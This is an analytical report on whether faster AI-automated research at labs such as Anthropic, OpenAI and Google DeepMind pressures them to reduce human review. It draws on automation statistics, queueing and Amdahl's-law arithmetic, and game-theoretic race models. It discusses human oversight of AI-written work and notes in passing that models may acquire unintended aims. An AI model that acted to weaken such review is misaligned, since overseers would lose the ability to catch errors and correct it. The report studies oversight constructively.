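# Competitive pressure to cut human sign-off in AI-automated research pipelines

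## Where people approve AI research, and how much of the work AI now does

AI companies use their existing models to help build new ones. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, AI systems write much of the code and carry out a growing part of the research. People still approve much of that work before it goes further. Each approval takes time, and a company that waits for one may fall behind a rival that does not. This may create competitive pressure to cut human sign-off, either by requiring fewer approvals or by examining the work less carefully before approving it. The approvals matter because they are one way a company can find mistakes in its research, or discover that a model has picked up aims its developers did not intend. They would matter more if AI systems came to design and build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

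### From an idea to a new model

A large AI model gets its abilities from training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its outputs score well on a huge stock of examples and tasks. Much AI research is a search for changes to training that produce a better model with the same computing power, or compute. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI divided the work into six phases (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and more than sixty tasks. It modelled this breakdown on O\*NET, the US database of occupations.

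Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn to program better if its practice tasks came in order of difficulty. Deciding means weighing this idea against others that would use the same staff and compute. Designing means planning a test, such as training two small models, one on sorted tasks and one on shuffled tasks, and comparing them on problems neither was trained on. Building means writing the sorting code and producing the dataset. The new code then has to be added to the lab's shared codebase, a step called merging. Merging is a typical checkpoint, where work waits for a check before it continues.

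Running the experiment may also require approval, because it takes up machines that other people need. A person or an automated system then has to watch both training runs for crashes and odd behaviour. If the model with the sorted tasks scores three points higher, analysing the result means working out whether the difference is real or comes from luck or a faulty test. A person may have to accept the result before anyone builds on it. Communicating the result means reporting it to the people who choose what goes into the lab's next main model.

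If the idea survives, it is tested again at a larger scale, where the approvals matter more. People have to approve a large training run, which can occupy a great deal of hardware for weeks, then decide when staff may start using the finished model and whether to release it. The decision about internal use is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it, but a model that staff have used for months has already contributed to the code and experiments behind its successor.

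OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes people making decisions at several of these points in the company's own research. They set priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers at the company directing and reviewing code that Claude writes, and an automated reviewer, also a Claude model, that reads proposed changes before they merge.

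### Approving a change without reading it

The amount of checking behind an approval can vary widely. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent, an AI system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, to speed up the program that feeds documents into a training run. An hour later the agent returns 3,000 changed lines and a short summary. The automatic tests pass. The engineer reads the summary and approves the change, and it merges.

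The engineer's approval counts as human sign-off because a named person let the work through, but there was no human review because nobody examined it. If the engineer had read all 3,000 lines and found nothing wrong, that would have been review, but the engineer might still not have understood the program's effects. For example, the new program might be faster because it skips files that are slow to open, most of which are long documents. Only an engineer who understood this would know that the next model would learn from fewer long texts. The lab's log would have the same entry in every case, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of how closely anyone looked.

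*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction by defining oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. The engineer who read only the summary exercised control, but with very little information.

### How much of the work AI does

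Automation has gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched its coding agent in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

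The share of code written by AI also leaves out the rest of the research pipeline. Epoch AI used a broader measure, rating each task in its taxonomy from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the scale is useful here because level 4 includes human approval by definition, while level 5 largely removes it.

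Anthropic also uses the word "leads" to describe its own research. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The share had been 1% five months earlier. If "leads" means what it does on Epoch AI's scale, people were still approving the output of that work, but the figure doesn't show how much of it they read.

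OpenAI instead compared how long its agents ran with how long its people worked. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. The ratio does not measure what agents achieve, since an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends a day solving the problem.

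Success rates measure more directly what agents achieve. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model for users). A lab could therefore have much better reason to leave an agent unsupervised at some points in the pipeline than at others.

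People still make most of the decisions. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August 2026, even as their use grew in every phase. In Anthropic's clearest example of autonomous research, people also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

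There are early signs that AI models are also getting better at deciding what to do next in an investigation, a choice that labs still leave mainly to people. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from the best model of November 2025 as better 51% of the time, and the answer from the best model of April 2026 as better 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had erred, the results do not show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's.

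### Whether the research itself has sped up

None of these figures shows that better models arrive sooner, because an engineer can merge eight times as much code and still wait just as long for a training run. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI help has sustained a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed.

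The most thorough outside estimate is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

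The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, against time and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models, which may mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

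AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, with other factors mattering more in late 2025. In a comment on the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested that the acceleration might instead come from training models to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, around the time it began this kind of training, and nobody credited coding agents, which were then too weak. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit later.

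Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, which the public models alone would have allowed. But nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a line that stays steeper, so the unreleased models do not settle the dispute. METR's reasoning about the role of AI might settle it, but Anthropic redacted that reasoning.

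Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The estimate of two still deserves some weight, because the evaluators saw much more than they could publish. But outsiders can test only the benchmark part, which alone is compatible with a small acceleration. Anthropic's own figure was close to two. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, and METR calculated that one indicator in the private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97.

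Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times as much labour from people and agents, with wide uncertainty. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her model, capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each had contributed equally to the old pace, and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments, and if the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold rise then requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

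In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The labour figure may be more informative for approvals, because the amount of code, experiments and results reaching a checkpoint depends more on how much work gets done than on how quickly benchmark scores rise.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They examine how automation affects both. They do not try to say how much oversight a lab needs in absolute terms, because people disagree about how much speed or money a given amount of safety is worth.

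Automation could narrow the gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a lab can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. More capable systems might also make fewer errors than people do. But automation could also widen the gap. Agents produce more code and more experiments to check, their results may be harder to follow, and researchers who no longer write code themselves may stop knowing a system well enough to spot its faults. If each new model is a bigger advance than the last, a wrong decision about it also does more harm.

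Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight a lab achieves from its capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools it could use. A lab may have all of these and still leave work unchecked, out of negligence or because checking takes time and money. For example, automation might free researchers' time for review, but they could instead use that time to make the next model more capable, which would add to the work that needs checking.

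## The case that faster research makes each human check more costly

If AI shortens the work around a check but not the check itself, the same two days of review hold up more research than they used to. The argument that competition will therefore wear away human review has five steps:

1. AI speeds up the rest of the research process, but people do not review work any faster.
2. Human review therefore takes up a growing share of the time between an idea and a result.
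3. Cutting review therefore speeds up research by a larger factor than it did before.
4. Labs value that extra speed highly, because a rival could otherwise get ahead.
5. So labs cut review.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the whole argument. It reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. According to the report, more automated research would probably leave less time for human review, because the work would go faster and because leading companies are under strong pressure to move fast. Toner, Beers and colleagues expect companies to automate as quickly as they can, even if the companies regret the loss of oversight. The pressure to cut review depends partly on how much faster a lab can go by skipping a check.

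### Review as a share of the research cycle

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speedup from making one part of a process faster. If that part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast. Because the rest of the process still takes as long as before, the whole can never become more than 1/(1 − p) times as fast, however large k gets.

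Suppose one cycle of research takes eight days of work followed by two days of human review. A lab that dropped review would finish in eight days instead of ten, making it 1.25 times as fast. Now suppose AI does the work ten times faster. The work takes 0.8 days and review still takes two, so the cycle lasts 2.8 days. The lab is 3.6 times as fast as before, and review has gone from 20% of the cycle to 71%. Dropping review now would shorten the cycle to 0.8 days, making the lab another 3.5 times as fast.

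In general, if the work originally took w days, AI does it k times faster and review takes r days, then dropping review makes the cycle 1 + rk/w times as fast. A lab can also benefit from just shortening review. Halving review to one day would cut the automated cycle to 1.8 days, while doubling the AI's speed again would cut it only to 2.4 days.

Review takes two days per cycle both before and after automation, but the amount of other work the lab could do in that time rises from a quarter of a cycle's work to two and a half cycles' work. The argument therefore assumes that the lab has enough worthwhile work to fill the time. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it has the capacity to pursue. That supports the assumption, although it also suggests that review is not the only thing holding the company back.

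Anthropic applied Amdahl's law to itself in its June 2026 essay, reporting that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" as more code moved through the company. The essay gives no figures for how long changes wait, so the size of the bottleneck is unclear. Anthropic expects engineers to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and to spend that time reviewing instead. OpenAI predicts more generally that the tasks AI is worst at will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

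### When changes queue for review

The worked example treats review as a fixed two days. In practice, a change often waits while the reviewer handles earlier ones, and the wait grows as AI produces more changes. A standard queue model, M/M/1, can be used to roughly estimate the delay. It assumes that a single reviewer takes changes in order of arrival, that changes arrive at random (a Poisson process), and that review times vary at random around a fixed average (an exponential distribution). If the reviewer can handle μ changes a day and λ arrive, the average change takes 1/(μ − λ) days from arrival to the end of review.

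If a reviewer can handle ten changes a day and eight arrive, each change takes half a day on average to get through review. If arrivals rise 19%, to 9.5 a day, that average quadruples to two days. Reading a change takes a tenth of a day in both cases, and the rest is waiting. Above ten arrivals a day, the queue grows without limit.

Real reviews may vary less than the model assumes. If every review took exactly a tenth of a day, the averages would be 0.3 days and 1.05 days, but the limit of ten a day would not change.

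When changes queue for review, r rises with k, so the gain from cutting review grows faster than it would if r stayed fixed at two days. Small cuts to review also become attractive. If 9.5 changes arrive each day and the lab exempts about one in six from review, the rest get through review in a quarter of the time.

Ordinary software companies already show signs of this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and their review time rose by 91%. Their pull requests were also 154% larger on average, so some of the extra time may have gone into reading the code rather than waiting for a reviewer.

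*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. After the goal was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

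The company kept up mainly by letting more work skip human review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

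When work queues up for approval, human review can become less thorough without anyone at the company deciding to cut it, even though human sign-off stays in place. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes reviewers under time pressure who inspect changes hastily, miss more defects, or approve changes with little more than "looks good to me".

### Computing time limits the gain

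The worked example also leaves out the time experiments take to run. Suppose each cycle needs five days of computing that AI cannot shorten, on top of the eight days of work and two of review. Before automation, the cycle lasts 15 days, and dropping review makes it 1.15 times as fast. Once AI does the work ten times faster, the cycle lasts 7.8 days with review and 5.8 without, so dropping review makes it only 1.34 times as fast.

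With c days of computing, the formula becomes 1 + r/(w/k + c). Even if AI did the work instantly, the factor would only reach 1 + r/c, which is 1.4 in this example. Automation still makes review longer relative to the rest of the cycle, but the increase is much smaller than the one from 1.25 to 3.5.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) provides evidence on the importance of computing time, based on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

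Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute. Overall, they thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, far less than 900 times. The most cautious researcher thought that three years of progress would take two years, and ten years would take four or five. The most optimistic thought that 60 years of progress would take three.

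Much of the disagreement was about how much more progress better choices could get from the same compute. One researcher thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times as fast, while another expected a gain of 15% to 20%. Small experiments can mislead because some techniques work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human ratings of a model's answers, which worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

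These estimates can be applied to the example, though only crudely, because the researchers also allowed for better experiments, not just quicker ones. If near-instant labour would make the whole cycle only twice as fast, the cycle must include about ten days of computing. Dropping review once AI does the work ten times faster would then speed up the cycle by a factor of 1.19. If near-instant labour would make the cycle 20 times as fast, computing takes only about half a day, and dropping review would speed up the cycle by a factor of 2.5. The incentive to drop review could therefore be modest or strong, depending on how much near-instant labour would speed up research, and lab researchers disagreed widely about that.

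The interviews are weak evidence for present conditions. Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks and spoke to them in March 2024, well before AI wrote most of the code at leading labs. The scenario also assumed that the whole company was automated, including its reviewers, so nobody estimated how much human review would slow research. The answers are more useful as evidence about computing time, which would still limit research even if people did not.

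The share of time that goes to review rather than computing also varies within a lab. A fix to an internal tool may need no long run, so review could take up most of the time. By contrast, two days of review before a 30-day training run add less than 7%. The pressure to cut review should therefore be strongest for everyday code changes and small experiments, and weaker for the decision to start a large run. Where experiments already wait for machines, reviewers can read the code in the meantime, so review may add no delay.

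Dropping human review speeds research less if other steps still depend on people, just as it does if computing is the limit. Toner and colleagues describe a view in which AI automates coding and experiments but not tasks such as devising new research programmes, so those tasks still limit the pace of progress. They also describe an "expanding pie" view, in which researchers keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI cannot yet do. Other experts at the workshop expected AI to overcome such bottlenecks quickly. In that case, human review could become the last slow step, unless AI reviewers took it over too.

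### Keeping review without waiting for it

A lab could also keep human review but stop waiting for it, merging each change immediately and starting the next cycle while someone examines the change over the following two days. If one change in ten were faulty, and each fault meant redoing two days of work, the lab would lose an average of 0.2 days per cycle instead of two.

Compute also doesn't have to sit idle while one project waits. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing hardware assigned to one type of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed hardware. A delay to one project can therefore set a lab back less than its length suggests, provided the lab has other useful work ready.

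Human review no longer works as a checkpoint if the research continues without waiting for it. That may be acceptable for a change to a tool, which engineers can undo, but it is riskier for a change to training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that a flaw that reaches a trained model may be impossible to detect, and that correcting it means retraining the model.

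Reviewing in parallel also doesn't reduce the amount of reading. With 0.8 days of work and 0.2 days lost to faults, the lab in the example would finish a cycle every day, and each cycle would still need two days of review. The lab would need two full-time reviewers, whereas before automation one person spent two days in every ten on review.

Engineers who no longer write code could provide some of that time. Suppose the eight days of work and two of review were all staff time, and a person still has to supervise the AI for the 0.8 days the work now takes. A fully reviewed cycle then takes 2.8 staff-days instead of ten, so the same team can complete 3.6 times as many cycles. The lab would need 3.5 times as many staff to review everything and still match the pace it could reach without review. A rich lab might be willing to pay the extra wages to avoid the delay.

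But even a lab with plenty of money can't quickly find people who know its systems well enough to find faults in them. Adding people also creates work. One researcher Forethought interviewed warned that people in a larger workforce might just end up reviewing each other's code, as happens in companies where development slows as they add engineers.

Reading only some of the work would save staff time. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of outputs that an organisation can check. If machines can do a share m of the checking, people have V hours available, and each of G outputs needs κ hours of human attention, the share is m + (1 − m) × V/(κG), up to a maximum of 1. If machines do 20% of the checking and staff have time for half of the rest, the organisation can check 60% of its output. If output then doubles while staff numbers stay the same, the share falls to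 40%.

The value of checking 40% depends on which 40% is checked. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that having a person read every line "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity", and recommends matching the checks to the risk. A risky change might need independent tests, a security check and a limited trial, while a documentation edit would need far less.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) uses simple features, such as file type and change size, to predict which AI-written changes will take the most effort to review. Reviewers could use these predictions to decide where to focus. In a dataset of 33,707 changes, the 20% ranked highest included 69% of the high-effort ones. However, the effort a change takes to review doesn't reliably indicate its risk. A two-line change that drops long documents from a model's training data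 would be quick to read but could still do a lot of damage.

Random sampling is better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. Someone who reads one change in ten has a 10% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once, but an 88% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it occurs in 20 changes. Bodkin and colleagues propose a form of sampling where independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. The process takes little effort because auditors examine only some of the research, and people have a reason to understand all their work because any of it might be picked. But most of the work would still go ahead before an auditor looked at it.

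These alternatives weaken the claim that a lab must choose between review and speed. But all of them except hiring reduce how much a person examines before work goes ahead. A lab that adopted them would still be cutting human review at its checkpoints, though more carefully, so the argument would be partly right.

### What rivals add

The same arithmetic applies to a lab with no competitors. As AI improved, review would take a larger share of the lab's time, and cutting it would speed up research more than before. The lab might also want the extra speed to earn revenue from a better model sooner, avoid paying for idle chips, or meet managers' targets. The company that He and colleagues studied was responding to an internal target. Competition in its market may have prompted the target, but the data do not show whether it did.

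Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. In their model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking the result can fall. Eventually, using unchecked AI becomes "privately rational", because a firm keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk. Competition can strengthen that incentive, but a firm without competitors would still have it.

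Spending two more days on review delays any lab's result by two days, but a lab with a close rival may also lose its lead, and with it customers or staff. Anthropic makes a related point when it says that a pause by one lab alone would mainly change who the front-runner was. How much checking a lab gives up to avoid falling behind therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

An organisation may strongly want speed and still require human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) contrasts companies such as OpenAI and StrongDM, which have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement, with guidelines from Debian and OWASP that require human review of every pull request. Debian is a volunteer project that makes an operating system, and OWASP is a nonprofit that works on software security. Neither competes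 commercially, which fits the idea that competition affects whether organisations keep human review, but they also differ from the companies in what they make and whom they answer to.

Why labs cut human review affects what would relieve the pressure to do so. If they mainly fear one another, an agreement that bound all of them could remove much of that pressure. But if they mainly want faster research for its own sake, each would have a reason to cut review even without rivals. A fall in human review at a lab would therefore not be enough to show that competition caused it.

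## What race models say about giving up safety for speed

A lab deciding whether to cut review to go faster has to consider what its rivals will do. Race models are a mathematical way to study this decision. In these models, several rivals compete to finish first, and each chooses how much safety work to do, knowing that it slows them down. The models show which choices the rivals would settle on, and whether different choices would have left all of them better off.

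### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two equally good labs are competing to build a model worth 100 to whichever builds it first. The loser gets nothing, and if the winner's model causes a disaster, neither lab gets anything. Each lab can keep human review or cut it. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts review, that lab goes faster and wins 80% of the time. The winner's model causes a disaster 5% of the time if the lab kept review and 25% of the time if the lab cut it.

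If both labs keep review, each gets 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 on average. If both cut it, each gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 100 = 37.5. If only one cuts it, that lab gets 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60 and the other gets 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19.

A lab therefore does better by cutting review whether its rival keeps it (60 instead of 47.5) or cuts it (37.5 instead of 19). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs cut review and both end up worse off than if they had kept it (37.5 instead of 47.5). Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 25%.

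Changing a single number can remove the dilemma. An outcome in the table is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither lab could do better by changing only its own choice.

| Case | Both keep review | Both cut it | Lab that cuts alone | Lab that keeps alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 47.5 | 37.5 | 60 | 19 | Both cut |
| Disaster risk after cutting is 45% | 47.5 | 27.5 | 44 | 19 | Both keep, or both cut |
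| Cutting alone wins only 60% of the time | 47.5 | 37.5 | 45 | 38 | Both keep |

If cutting review carries a 45% risk of disaster, a lab that trusts its rival to keep review should keep it too, because cutting would lower its payoff from 47.5 to 44. But a lab that expects its rival to cut should also cut, because that would raise its payoff from 19 to 27.5. Keeping review has the higher expected payoff only if the lab is at least 71% sure that its rival will do the same. The better choice depends on the rival in this way when the risk after cutting is between about 41% and 62%. Below that range, cutting is better whatever the rival does, and above it, keeping review is always better.

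If a lab that cuts review while its rival keeps it wins only 60% of the time, the extra speed isn't worth the extra risk, whatever the rival does. With the original risks, a lab has reason to cut review regardless of its rival's choice only if being the only one to cut would raise its chance of winning from 50% to more than about 63%. So a lab has this incentive only if the time review takes substantially affects who wins.

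### Choosing how much safety to give up

Real labs can cut review by a little or a lot, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of choice. Several later papers start from its model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

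A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, as in the two-lab game. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 2, the most capable team could be ahead of the least capable by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

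Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. For example, a team might know its staff and budget but not how hard the AI will be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lower safety hurts the team only if it wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Extra teams add danger because the expected loss shrinks as n grows, since each team is less likely to be the one whose AI fails, while the gain from cutting safety doesn't depend on n.

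If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Teams take more care the more capable they are, because a capable team is likely to win anyway and a weak one would probably lose without taking risks.

If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second-best team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would make winning worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), so the second team has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. A leader with a rival close behind has to cut almost all its precautions to stay ahead.

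The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas produce when μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In these examples, more teams, more enmity and more information all increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability, the winner builds a risky AI only when every team is weak, because a strong team would win and take care. If all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close, even if both are strong.

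However, adding teams can make the race safer when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, because it is less likely that all of them are weak. At μ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low.

A more recent model supports the main result about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though building the AI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a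 firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

### What rivals know about each other

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It is about states competing over military technology, but the structure is similar. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

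Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because giving up safety then does more to improve a state's chances. Public information makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and being close is less of a reason to cut corners, so public information makes the race safer overall. In the worked example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information was riskier only when decisiveness (m) was above 6.

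The race to build long-range missiles illustrates the danger of secrecy. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, or when states expect research to go quickly. Both conditions seem to fit automated AI research, where each model builds on the last. If so, labs that knew they were nearly tied might have more reason to cut review.

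But in these models, each side chooses its safety level only once. If labs can watch each other and respond, information can also help them hold back. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Further progress by either firm takes customers from the other. When the danger is low, each firm continues whatever the other does, but when it is high, each would rather stop if the other does too.

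If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where continuing alone would no longer be worthwhile, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. But if the delay in noticing is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be willing to stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, seeing a rival's decision sooner can at first make things worse, because each firm waits for the other to stop first.

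*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up and slow down. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. When the risk of racing is low, the firms race. When it is high, only holding back is stable. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

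The boundaries depend on three numbers: how much a firm's profit grows with its own capability (α), how much a rival's capability reduces it (β), and the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed (g). If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is unstable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

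Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its internal progress until it releases a model. In the middle range, a longer delay before release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting in outside evaluators such as METR. A lab similarly has trouble seeing how its rivals review their work internally, so it might suspect them of cutting review even when they haven't.

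### Whether safer technology makes a race safer

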